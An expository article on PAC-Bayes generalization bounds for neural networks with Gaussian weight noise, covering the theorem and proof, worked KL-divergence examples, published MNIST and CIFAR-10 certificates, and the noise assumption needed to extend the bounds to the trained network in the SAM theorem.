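# Gaussian weight noise in PAC-Bayes bounds, and what must be assumed about test error under noise

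## What is a PAC-Bayes bound, and how does Gaussian noise enter it?

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the error of a randomized predictor on new data in terms of its error on the training data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the limit holds with high probability over the draw of the training data, and up to a stated margin. "Bayes" refers to the bound's two probability distributions, a prior and a posterior. For neural networks, the randomness is usually Gaussian noise on the weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The bound then applies to the noisy network, which redraws its weights for every prediction and is also called a Gibbs classifier or stochastic classifier. The trained network is the ordinary one, with fixed weights.

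Let w be the vector of a network's weights. The training loss L_S(w) is the average loss on the n examples of the training set S. The test loss L_D(w) is the expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution D that S was drawn from, and unlike the training loss, it cannot be observed. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, these are the training error and the test error.

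If a network's weights w are fixed before anyone looks at the data, L_S(w) and L_D(w) are close. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, gives L_D(w) ≤ L_S(w) + sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1−δ. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the square-root term is under 0.007. In practice, training picks w because it does well on S, so the inequality no longer applies.

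Training error can be much lower than test error. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of predicting from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the sample has n of them, and the learner may pick any table that assigns "even" or "odd" to each ID. Some table fits the sample perfectly, so the training error is zero. But at least half of the students are outside the sample, and the table's predictions for them are no better than random guesses, so its expected test error is at least 1/4.

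Large networks are capable of the same thing. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, recall an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who trained image classifiers with millions of weights on randomly shuffled labels and still reached roughly zero training error. The same architectures, trained on the true labels, generalize well. A bound that depends only on the architecture cannot tell these two cases apart, so a useful one has to depend on the particular solution that training found. (A held-out test set would measure the error more cheaply and more precisely. The attraction of a bound is that it connects test error to some property of the solution.)

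One way to do this is to rank the candidates before seeing any data. Give each predictor h in a countable list a prior probability P(h). Then, with probability at least 1−δ, every h in the list satisfies

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + sqrt( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, describes ln(1/P(h)) as the description length of h. A predictor with lower prior probability takes more bits to specify and has a weaker guarantee. In the birthday example there are 2^(2n) tables, so under a uniform prior the square root is at least 0.83. The resulting bound holds for the memorizing table but is too weak to be useful.

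This version fails for real-valued weights because a continuous prior gives each weight vector probability zero, which makes ln(1/P) infinite. A region of weight space, however, has positive probability, and a distribution spread over a region can have a finite description length. PAC-Bayes bounds therefore concern a distribution Q over weights instead of a single weight vector w.

### The theorem

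Let P be a distribution over weight vectors that does not depend on the training set, and let the loss lie between 0 and 1. The n training examples are independent draws from D. Then, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of S, the following holds for all distributions Q at once:

E_Q[L_D] ≤ E_Q[L_S] + sqrt( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n−1)) ).

This is the form that Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *Generalization bounds*, prove in their lecture notes. On the left is the test loss of a predictor that draws its weights from Q afresh each time. The first term on the right is the training loss of that same randomized predictor, with the noise included. The square root is the complexity term. It shrinks as n grows, and it grows with the KL divergence,

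KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ ln(Q(w)/P(w)) ],

which is zero when Q = P and becomes large when Q concentrates where P has little mass. If Q = P the training set has had no influence, and with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01 the complexity term is about 0.012. Other versions of the theorem differ mainly in the small logarithmic term. McAllester's has ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2 over 2n−1, and Seldin gives a slightly tighter ln(2√n/δ) over 2n.

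P is called the prior and Q the posterior, but both terms can mislead readers who know Bayesian statistics. The prior need not express anyone's belief, and a poor choice of P makes the bound large but still valid. Q need not come from P by Bayes' rule, as *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) stresses. To avoid this confusion, Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) use the terms "pre-distribution" and "post-distribution" in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*

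The theorem is usable because it holds for all Q at once. Somebody can train a network by any method, build a Q around it, try several more and keep the one with the smallest bound, without weakening the guarantee. Seldin compares older bounds, whose complexity term depends on the whole class of predictors, to a buffet where guests pay at the door, and PAC-Bayes bounds to one where they pay on the way out for what they took.

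P, unlike Q, cannot be chosen after training. Otherwise, we could set P = Q, which would make the KL divergence zero for any predictor. The theorem would then imply that the birthday table's test error is very close to its training error of zero, when its true test error is at least 1/4.

The proof shows exactly where the restriction enters. What follows is the argument of Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz, very slightly adapted. Let Δ(w) be the amount by which L_D(w) exceeds L_S(w), or zero if it does not. For any fixed S and any Q, the definition of KL and the concavity of the logarithm give

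2(n−1) E_Q[Δ²] − KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ ln( e^(2(n−1)Δ²) P/Q ) ] ≤ ln E_P[ e^(2(n−1)Δ²) ].

The right-hand side no longer contains Q, so a single bound on it holds for every Q. We then average the expression inside the logarithm over random training sets S. Because P is the same for every S, we can average over S first, with w fixed, and then over w. For each fixed w, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average over S is at most n. If P depended on S, we could not swap the averages this way, and the proof would fail.

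By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean at most n exceeds n/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, every Q satisfies 2(n−1) E_Q[Δ²] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ). Because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, we can replace E_Q[Δ²] with (E_Q[Δ])². Dividing by 2(n−1) and taking the square root then gives the theorem.

A sharper version exists for error rates. It limits the divergence between two coins, one with the noisy network's training error as its bias and the other with its test error:

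kl(E_Q[L_S] ‖ E_Q[L_D]) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n−1).

Dziugaite and Roy derive the square-root form from this using the inequality 2(q−p)² ≤ kl(q‖p). The conversion loses most when the training error is near zero. In that case, if the right-hand side is a small number c, the kl form limits the test error to about c, while the square-root form limits it only to about sqrt(c/2).

### Gaussian prior and posterior

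To apply the theorem to a trained network with k weights, one needs a P and a Q whose KL divergence is computable. The usual choice is a Gaussian for each:

P = N(0, σ_P² I) and Q = N(w, σ² I).

A draw from Q is the trained weight vector plus independent noise of standard deviation σ on every weight, w + ε. That is the noisy network, and σ is the noise scale. A draw from P is pure noise around zero. Convenience is the main motive for the Gaussian shape. For these two distributions

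KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ (kσ² + ‖w‖²)/σ_P² − k + k ln(σ_P²/σ²) ].

The prior variance σ_P² is still open. Setting the derivative with respect to it to zero gives the best value, σ_P² = σ² + ‖w‖²/k, which is the average squared size of a noisy weight. With this value the first fraction equals k and cancels, leaving

KL(Q‖P) = (k/2) ln( 1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²) ).

The best σ_P² can't be used directly as the prior variance, because it depends on w, which depends on the data. The standard fix is to choose a list of priors in advance. Dziugaite and Roy use variances of the form c·exp(−j/b) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with b and c fixed beforehand, and let the bound for the j-th prior fail with probability at most 6δ/(π²j²). These probabilities add up to δ, so all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and one can pick the best afterwards. For a million weights, a list that starts at 0.1 and whose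 neighbouring variances differ by 1% adds less than 20 to the numerator under the square root in the cases below, where the KL divergence is at least 4,900.

Take k = 1,000,000 weights, n = 50,000 examples, ‖w‖ = 30 and δ = 0.01. A typical weight then has size 0.03. The noise vector ε has length very close to σ√k = 1000σ, compared with 30 for the weight vector.

| Noise scale σ | Length of noise vector | KL divergence | Complexity term |
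|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 1,151,000 | 3.39 |
| 0.03 | 30 | 347,000 | 1.86 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 43,100 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 4,980 | 0.22 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bounds in the first two rows are vacuous and would hold even for a network that was always wrong. At σ = 0.01, the noise is a third as long as the weights and the bound is too large by more than a factor of three. Noise as long as the weights is still not enough to bring the complexity term below 1. The term drops below 1 only at about σ = 0.064, where the noise is more than twice as long as the weights. At σ = 0.1, the term is 0.66 and the noise is over three times as long as the weights. With zero training error, the sharper coin version would limit the test error at this σ to 0.58 instead of 0.66.

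The complexity term does not depend on whether the network can still classify anything under so much noise. That has to be tested empirically, and it affects the other term, E_Q[L_S], which is the training error with the noise switched on. Raising σ always lowers the KL divergence, but beyond some point it also greatly increases the training error. The sum could easily be worse at σ = 0.3 than at 0.1, even though the complexity term is smaller. The best bound comes from a σ that compromises between the two terms.

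As σ shrinks toward zero, the logarithm grows without limit. At σ = 0, Q puts all its mass on the trained weights, the KL divergence is infinite, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the trained network itself. Any bound on that network's test error has to start from the guarantee for the noisy network and then account for the effect of noise on test error.

When the noise vector is much longer than the weight vector, ln(1+x) in the formula is close to x, and the KL divergence is close to ‖w‖²/(2σ²), which doesn't depend on the number of weights, k. At σ = 0.1, this approximation gives 45,000, compared with the exact 43,100. When the noise vector is shorter than the weight vector, the divergence grows roughly in proportion to k, which makes the bound much looser for large networks. A network's size therefore affects the bound mostly through how much noise the network can tolerate.

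*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) finds that if the noisy network must keep its training error within a fixed tolerance, the KL divergence to a zero-centred Gaussian prior grows at least in proportion to the number of weights times the depth, because noise in early layers passes through all the later ones. The derivation uses a first-order expansion in the noise, which is reliable only when the noise is small, so the result is perhaps best read as a warning about typical scaling.

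Instead of zero, the prior can be centred at any point w₀ fixed before seeing the data, such as the random weights from which training starts. Then ‖w − w₀‖ replaces ‖w‖ in every formula. If training had moved the weights by a distance of only 10, the complexity term at σ = 0.1 would be 0.22 instead of 0.66.

### Flatness and the noise trade-off

How much noise a solution tolerates depends on the shape of the training loss around it. For a smooth loss and small σ, a second-order expansion gives

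E[L_S(w+ε)] ≈ L_S(w) + (σ²/2) × (Hessian trace),

where the Hessian trace is the sum of the second derivatives of the training loss over all weights. The first-order term vanishes because the noise is as likely to push a weight up as down. A solution is flat if the training loss rises little when the weights move, and sharp if it rises a lot. To keep the rise below 0.01 at σ = 0.1, the Hessian trace would have to be at most 2, summed over all million weights. This is only a rough guide, since nothing ensures that a second-order expansion is still accurate for noise three times as long as the weights.

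Flatness matters to the bound because a flat solution permits a large σ with little increase in training error, and a large σ means a small KL divergence. Dziugaite and Roy started from the hypothesis that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, finds good solutions only where a fairly large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them. If that holds, a broad Q fits inside the volume. Flatness here describes only the training loss, and it does not determine how noise affects the test loss.

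Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, measured the trade-off in 2001 on networks with two hidden units and 100 or 200 training examples. After training a network, they searched for the noise variance on each weight that lowered training accuracy by a set amount, 5% on one problem and 1% on the other, with the other weights fixed. Adding noise to all the weights at once usually lowered accuracy too much, so they scaled every variance down by a common factor until the total loss of accuracy matched the target. A weight that has little effect on accuracy gets a large variance and so contributes little to the KL divergence.

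They also varied how much extra training error they allowed. The complexity kept falling as they allowed more, but the bound fell and then rose again, with its minimum near the 1% and 5% they had started from. So a useful compromise existed on these tiny problems. The search does not carry over to large networks, where, as Dziugaite and Roy point out, a single weight often has a negligible effect on the training error, so its separate sensitivity means little.

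### Origins

Researchers used Gaussian noise to limit the information in weights before the PAC-Bayes theorem existed. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, proposed that a network generalizes well if its weights contain much less information than the training outputs do. They imagined a sender who knows the correct outputs and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits the weights and then the network's errors, and the best network is the one with the shortest total message.

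Noisy weights take fewer bits to send than precise ones. The sender uses random bits to pick an exact value for each weight from its posterior Q, and encodes that value with a prior P that both sides know. Once the receiver has the weights and the errors, he can reconstruct the training outputs, rerun the learning algorithm and recover Q, and with it the random bits that the sender used. Subtracting those bits leaves a net description length of exactly KL(Q‖P) for each weight. The noise also makes the errors larger, so they take more bits to send, and this coding argument therefore already contained the same trade-off between the two terms. Later writers on flat minima in the 1990s made the related point that the weights of a flat solution can be written down with fewer digits than those of a sharp one.

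Hinton and van Camp let the data determine the mean and variance of their prior during training, and they ignored the small number of bits needed to send these two parameters. This is harmless enough in a training method, but it would invalidate a guarantee, so later work needs the list of priors fixed in advance.

McAllester proved the PAC-Bayes guarantee in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999), building on a theorem he had published the year before. It is a general result about distributions over predictors, not specific to neural networks or Gaussian noise. Langford and Caruana applied it to neural networks with Gaussian weight noise by taking the distribution of the noisy weights as the posterior. Their bounds were two to three orders of magnitude below the best bound then available for a network with fixed weights, but they apply to the error of the noisy network, not the network that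 was trained.

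## What does the bound guarantee for the noisy network itself?

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for the noisy network regardless of how noise affects test error. It limits E[L_D(w+ε)], the average test loss of the networks that the noise produces. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to one fixed weight vector at a time and then averages, so it never compares the test loss at w with the test loss at w+ε and doesn't need the test loss to vary smoothly with the weights.

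The bound is useful only if noise does not raise the training error much, but we don't have to assume this, because we can estimate the noisy network's training error from the training set and some random draws of the noise. If noise ruins the network, the estimate will be high and the bound will be large, but it will still hold.

The bound limits the test error averaged over random draws of the weights. If the bound is 0.16, Markov's inequality allows up to a third of the draws to have a test error of 0.48 or more. Any single weight vector, including the centre w, has probability zero under a Gaussian, so its error could be anything without changing the average.

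### Giving each weight its own noise

The bounds in the previous section used one noise scale for all weights. A separate noise variance s_i for each weight makes the bound tighter, because some weights tolerate much more noise than others. With a prior centred at w₀ and a prior variance λ for every weight, the KL divergence is a sum over the weights:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ_i ½ [ s_i/λ − 1 + ln(λ/s_i) + (w_i − w₀_i)²/λ ].

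The terms without w_i cancel when s_i = λ, so a weight whose noise is as wide as the prior contributes only through its distance from the prior's centre. A weight whose noise variance has to be 100 times smaller than the prior's contributes at least 1.8. Any weight the network hardly uses should therefore have noise about as wide as the prior.

Langford and Caruana chose the widths with their weight-by-weight search on a synthetic problem and a census dataset, and their bounds were below 1 even though the training sets were tiny. The noise also raised the error less on new data than on the training data. On the census problem, it typically raised the test error by about 0.5 points, half the rise they had allowed on the training set. The bound was a rough guide to when training should stop. It was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples on both problems, while the true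 error was lowest after about 6,000 on the synthetic problem and 18,000 on the census one.

### Gradient descent on the bound

Searching for the variances one weight at a time fails for large networks, so Dziugaite and Roy replaced the search with gradient descent on the bound, which adjusts all the variances together.

They trained fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers on 55,000 images from MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They drew the initial weights w₀ at random with a standard deviation of 0.04, and 20 passes over the data with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) brought the training error to 0.002 or less.

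Dziugaite and Roy next put a Gaussian, Q, around the SGD solution, with a separate variance for each weight that started at the weight's absolute value. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random initialization, w₀, and they report much better bounds with this centre than with zero. Reordering the 600 units of a hidden layer changes the weight vector but not the function, so a prior centred at zero has to spread its mass over all the orderings. Random initialization already favours one ordering, and training is unlikely to swap it for another. For a prior that treats all orderings alike, they also considered averaging Q over the orderings. This could lower the KL divergence by at most ln(600!), about 3,240, for a layer of 600 units, but they found no practical way to compute the reduction.

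They wanted to minimize the sum of the noisy training error and the complexity term. An error rate is a step function of the weights, so it has no useful gradient, and they replaced it with the logistic loss, a smooth function that is never smaller than the error. They also used the square-root form of the bound, because the sharper coin version is flat wherever it reaches its maximum of 1, and gradient descent can't improve it there.

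At each step, the algorithm draws one noise vector, computes the perturbed network's loss on the training set, and updates the centre w, all the variances s_i and the prior variance λ. The experiment on the true labels used 200,000 such steps. The gradient of the loss narrows the noise on weights that affect the predictions, and the gradient of the KL divergence pulls everything else back toward the prior.

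The prior variance λ still has to come from the list fixed in advance. It was optimized as a continuous variable, then rounded to whichever neighbouring value on the list gave the better bound. At the starting value, λ = e^(−6), the union bound over the list adds about 12 to the numerator, which raises the final bound by less than 0.0003.

The last step is to measure the noisy training error. Its exact value is an average over all possible noise vectors, which is infeasible to compute, so they drew 150,000 weight vectors from Q and averaged their training errors. A standard tail bound adds 0.001 to 0.002 to this estimate to account for sampling error, and fails with probability at most 0.01. The PAC-Bayes bound fails with probability at most 0.025, so the final result holds with probability at least 0.965.

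### What the bounds came to

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, SGD network | Training error, noisy network | Test error, noisy network | KL divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| 1200 | 943,000 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 5,977 | 0.179 |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 5,791 | 0.170 |
| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 6,534 | 0.186 |
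| 1200, 1200 | 2,384,000 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 7,861 | 0.201 |
| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 0.508 | 0.112 | 0.503 | 201,131 | vacuous |

Anyone can check the first row by hand. The numerator of the complexity term is the KL divergence of 5,144 plus about 27 for the list of priors and the confidence level, if λ stayed near its starting value. Dividing 5,171 by n − 1 = 54,999 gives 0.0940. The bound is the largest error rate p for which kl(0.028‖p) is at most 0.0940. At p = 0.161,

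0.028 ln(0.028/0.161) + 0.972 ln(0.972/0.839) = −0.049 + 0.143 = 0.094,

which reproduces the published number. The square-root form gives 0.028 + sqrt(0.0940/2), or about 0.24. Inverting the coin version therefore removes about a third of the bound at no cost except a few steps of numerical root-finding.

Most of the gap between the bound of 0.161 and the noisy network's measured test error of 0.034 comes from the KL divergence. If the KL divergence were zero, the bound would be about 0.03. If the noisy training error were zero and the KL divergence unchanged, the bound would still be 0.09. The KL divergence also adds more to the bound at the actual training error of 0.028 than it would at zero.

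A KL divergence of 5,144 is small for a network of this size, averaging 0.011 per weight. A weight that stayed at its starting value and contributed this much would have a noise variance only about 20% below the prior's. Most weights must have distributions nearly indistinguishable from the prior, and the network classifies using only a small share of the information in its weights. This is why the bounds grow slowly with size. The largest network has five times as many weights as the first, but its KL divergence is only 1.7 times as large.

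Random labels are a useful check because no valid method should certify a network that has learned nothing. The KL divergence rose to 201,131, and the complexity term alone was 1.352. Dziugaite and Roy remark that a perfect optimizer would have increased the noise until the training error was near 0.5 and the KL divergence near zero. Their optimizer stopped at a training error of 0.112, so the procedure doesn't always find the best Q.

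None of the six bounds on true labels applies to the SGD network in the third column. They don't even apply to noise centred on it, because the optimizer was free to move the centre. Dziugaite and Roy write that moving it was necessary for bounds as tight as theirs. To see how far the centre had moved, they drew 10,000 weight vectors from Q and measured distances in units of each weight's noise. On the true labels, the SGD solution was closer to the new centre than any of the draws. But in hundreds of thousands of dimensions, nearly all draws are about the same distance from the centre, so the test shows only that the shift was shorter than a typical noise vector. If the noise assumption holds at the new centre, the bound carries over to the network there. A bound for the SGD network, which has a test error of 0.018, would need a separate argument.

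For comparison, they evaluated a bound based on the size of the weights for a noiseless network with one hidden layer of 600 units. The bound became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass over the data.

### Priors learned from part of the data

As the KL divergence causes most of the slack, later work has mostly tried to reduce it. A prior must not depend on the examples that the bound is evaluated on, but it may depend on others. So one can split the training set, train a network on the first part, centre the prior on the result, and evaluate the bound on the second part. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) writes this out explicitly. If the second part has m examples, the noisy network's test error is at most the p that solves

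kl(training error on the second part ‖ p) = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m,

where P may be any function of the first part. Q may still use all the data. The cost is that m is smaller than n. The gain is that the distance in the KL divergence now runs from a network trained on part of the data to one trained on all of it, and that distance can be very short.

Dziugaite and colleagues showed theoretically in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) that even the best prior that ignores the data can give a weaker bound than the best prior that may use a held-apart part of the data. In some cases, only the second bound is non-vacuous. Constructing the best prior that ignores the data would also require knowing the distribution D.

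Training the prior on part of the data can make the bound much smaller. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) reports results for noisy networks trained on all ten MNIST classes by minimizing PAC-Bayes bounds, including one derived from an inequality that is tighter than the usual square-root form when the error is below 1/4. With priors centred on random weights, the best bound was 0.316 for a fully connected network and 0.217 for a convolutional one. With priors trained on half of the data, the bounds fell to 0.028 and 0.016, against noisy test errors of 0.020 and 0.010. For the fully connected network, the KL divergence per example fell from 0.138 to 0.001.

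They also obtained a certificate of 0.167 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a 15-layer convolutional network and a prior trained on 70% of the data. All these certificates are for noisy networks.

In these cases, most of the learning happened before the bound was applied. In the CIFAR-10 example, the fixed network at the centre of the prior already had a test error of 0.149, and the final noisy network's was 0.148, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 per example. So the bound amounts to training a network on 35,000 images and testing it on the other 15,000. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) makes this objection and leaves learned priors out. A bound of this kind is valid and tight, but the objection is fair in one respect, because the bound does little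 to explain why the first 35,000 images were enough to learn from.

Without learned priors, progress has been slow. García-Pérez and co-authors derived tighter closed-form approximations to the coin version and a way to follow its gradient exactly, but a fully connected network on MNIST still reached 0.315, practically the same as five years earlier. Once they had tuned the weight of the KL term, three objectives all reached that number. The choice of approximation therefore matters little, and the KL divergence itself is the obstacle.

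On CIFAR-10, their best bound was 0.738, for a four-layer network with fewer than 10,000 weights. Random guessing has an error of 0.9. The noisy network itself classifies poorly, with a training error of about 0.59. Networks of nine or more layers gave vacuous bounds. García-Pérez and colleagues attribute this to the KL divergence, which grows with the number of weights even though a network uses far fewer directions.

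### Compressing the network

Another way to shorten the description is to compress the trained network by removing weights and storing the rest with fewer digits. The prior then gives each compressed network a probability that halves with every additional bit of its code, much like the ranked list of predictors in the previous section. Zhou and colleagues used this in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) to get the first non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. They call the bounds "far from tight". In their example, a tight bound for a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would require compressing it to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size they achieved. That is 246,000 bits, or 170,000 in the natural-log units of the KL divergence. If the compressed network kept its training accuracy,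 the coin version would limit its test error to about 0.32, compared with the true value of 0.30.

Lotfi and colleagues compressed much harder in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), by training only within a low-dimensional subspace of the weights and then storing the result with few digits. Their bounds were 0.116 on MNIST and 0.582 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that compression alone can explain many of the ways networks generalize. Zhang and Louis dispute this in *Position* (2025). They argue that the compressed network often has a large training error where the original has almost none, so a tight bound may reflect the quality of the compression scheme. They also found that the KL divergence in these bounds barely changes with training set size, although a good measure of complexity should reflect the amount of training data. Either way,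 the guarantee covers only the compressed network, not the original.

### The tightest current figures

In 2026 two groups certified unmodified networks with fixed weights, and both needed extra unlabelled data. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) starts from a simpler surrogate model that has a good bound. The trained network can only be wrong where the surrogate is wrong or where the two disagree, and unlabelled images are enough to measure how often they disagree. On CIFAR-10 this gave an error bound of 0.174 for a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, whose test error was 0.058.

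*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the best bounds for fixed networks trained from scratch, with 0.026 on MNIST, 0.124 on CIFAR-10 and 0.446 on CIFAR-100. The method uses no weight noise or KL divergence. It splits the training data into five parts and trains five further networks, each with one part left out. It then uses the part left out to test a simple classifier that labels an image by its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. The bound adds up that classifier's error, its disagreement with the network that produced the layer, and that network's disagreement with the one trained on all the data. This is closer to a held-out test than to a PAC-Bayes bound, so its tightness is little evidence of how much noise the weights can take.

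An experiment with a ResNet-18 suggests why noise-based bounds remain loose for modern networks. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 to every weight lowered the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67%, but a nearest-neighbour classifier using the same noisy network's last hidden layer still reached 84%. Most of the fragility was in the final layer, which a bound on the noisy network has to include.

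| Work | Network that the bound covers | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, random prior centre | noisy | 0.161 (two classes) | – |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, random prior centre | noisy | 0.217 | – |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, learned prior | noisy | 0.016 | 0.167 |
| García-Pérez and colleagues, random prior centre | noisy | 0.315 | 0.738 |
| Lotfi and colleagues | compressed copy | 0.116 | 0.582 |
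| Bazinet and colleagues | trained, fixed weights | – | 0.174 |
| Göring and colleagues | trained, fixed weights | 0.026 | 0.124 |

The architectures differ from row to row, so small differences mean little. Every bound in the table that relies on Gaussian weight noise covers only a noisy network. Dziugaite and Roy already noted in their conclusion that going back from stochastic to deterministic networks "may require additional structure".

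## What must be assumed to bound the trained network's own test error?

Most people who train a network want to use it as it is, with its weights left alone. An identity that holds for any loss and any noise links its test loss to that of the noisy network:

L_D(w) = E[L_D(w+ε)] + ( L_D(w) − E[L_D(w+ε)] ).

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the first term on the right. The bracket is the Jensen gap, the amount by which noise lowers the test loss on average. Its name comes from Jensen's inequality, which compares a function's value at an average point with the average of its values. Nothing in the PAC-Bayes theorem limits this gap, so a bound for the trained network needs a further ingredient. The simplest option is to assume that the gap is not positive:

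L_D(w) ≤ E[L_D(w+ε)].

The noise assumption is that adding Gaussian noise centred on the trained weights does not lower the test error on average. If it holds, any upper bound on the noisy network's average test error also applies to the trained network. If noise does lower the average test error, but by at most 0.01, the bound still applies to the trained network once 0.01 is added to it.

### The SAM theorem

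The best-known bound that rests on this assumption comes from *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020). The paper introduced SAM, a training method for finding weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low training loss. Each step of SAM computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient again there, and applies this second gradient to the original weights. A step takes twice as much computation as an ordinary one, but the method works well in practice. On ImageNet, it lowered the test error of a 152-layer classifier from 20.3% to 18.4%.

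Foret and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem, which they prove in an appendix. Let k be the number of weights, and let the loss lie between 0 and 1. If the noise assumption holds at w, then with probability at least 1−δ over the training set,

L_D(w) ≤ max_{‖ε‖≤ρ} L_S(w+ε) + sqrt( [ k ln(1 + (‖w‖²/ρ²)(1 + √(ln n / k))²) + 4 ln(n/δ) + 8 ln(6n+3k) ] / (n−1) ).

The first term is the worst training loss within a distance ρ of w, and the square root is the complexity term. SAM tries to make the first term small. The proof is a chain of inequalities:

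L_D(w) ≤ E[L_D(w+ε)] (the noise assumption)

E[L_D(w+ε)] ≤ E[L_S(w+ε)] + complexity term (PAC-Bayes)

E[L_S(w+ε)] ≤ max_{‖ε‖≤ρ} L_S(w+ε) + 1/√n (a tail bound on the length of the noise)

The PAC-Bayes line is the standard theorem with a Gaussian prior centred at zero and a Gaussian posterior centred at w. Its complexity term is

sqrt( [ ¼ k ln(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²)) + ¼ + ln(n/δ) + 2 ln(6n+3k) ] / (n−1) ),

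where the first part is half the KL divergence, and the last part pays for a list of prior variances fixed in advance.

The tail bound replaces an average over noise with a maximum over a ball. The squared length of the noise vector, divided by σ², follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom, which concentrates around k. A standard inequality implies that ‖ε‖² exceeds σ²(k + 2√(kt) + 2t) with probability at most e^(−t). Taking t = ½ ln n makes this probability 1/√n, and the threshold is then no larger than σ²(√k + √(ln n))². So if

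σ = ρ / (√k + √(ln n)),

a random draw lands inside the ball of radius ρ with probability at least 1 − 1/√n. Inside the ball, the training loss is at most the maximum. Outside, it is at most 1. That gives the third line. Foret and colleagues then absorb the extra 1/√n, which is 0.0045 for 50,000 examples, by doubling the whole complexity term. This is where the factors of 4 and 8 in the theorem come from.

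The second and third lines are theorems, but the first is an assumption about a quantity that nobody can observe. According to the appendix, the assumption means that noise "should not decrease the test error", which can be expected in practice of the final solution but not necessarily of every w. The appendix gives no evidence for this expectation.

An earlier version of the paper did not make the role of the assumption clear. Its informal theorem in the main text included "some technical conditions" on the test loss, but the proof in the appendix ended by substituting σ into the noisy network's bound, as if that bound already covered the trained network. The proof also did not account for noise draws that land outside the ball. The final version corrects both problems and cites the assumption by name in the last step.

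### Which way the inequality points

The theorem requires that adding noise to the weights does not lower the test error. Readers may expect it to require that noise does not raise the test error, because much of the literature on flatness treats robustness to noise as desirable.

Suppose a trained network has a test error of 0.06. If noise raises the error to 0.10 and PAC-Bayes certifies that the noisy network's error is at most 0.30, then 0.30 also bounds the trained network's error, though more loosely than necessary. If noise instead lowers the error to 0.04 and PAC-Bayes certifies at most 0.05, the bound holds for the noisy network but not for the trained one. It is therefore enough to assume that noise does not lower the test error, which is true even when noise ruins the network.

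The bound covers the trained network itself if adding noise does not lower test error on average. For the bound to be small enough to be useful, noise must also not raise the training loss much. Langford and Caruana's census networks met both conditions because their training and test errors both rose slightly under noise.

The noise assumption also can't hold for every w. A network trained on deliberately wrong labels can misclassify nearly everything in a ten-class problem. Heavy noise makes its predictions close to random guesses, which are wrong only 90% of the time. The noise therefore lowers the test error, and the bound for the noisy network is not a valid bound on the error of w itself. The PAC-Bayes step holds for all w at once, but the noise assumption has to hold at the particular weights that training returns. Foret and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the final solution.

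### How much noise the proof uses

Foret and colleagues state their theorem's assumption with noise N(0, ρ) on each weight, where ρ is the standard deviation. But their proof needs a far smaller standard deviation, σ = ρ/(√k + √(ln n)).

In the running example of a million weights, 50,000 training examples and ‖w‖ = 30, setting ρ = 0.05, the value Foret and colleagues used for ImageNet, makes the proof's σ about 0.00005. The noise on each weight is then about 600 times smaller than a typical weight, and the whole noise vector has length 0.05. If each weight had noise of standard deviation 0.05, as the theorem's notation suggests, the noise vector would have length 50, longer than the weight vector. The network would probably do no better than chance, and the assumption would hold simply because the noise had destroyed the network. That would not help the proof, which needs the inequality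 at σ = 0.00005.

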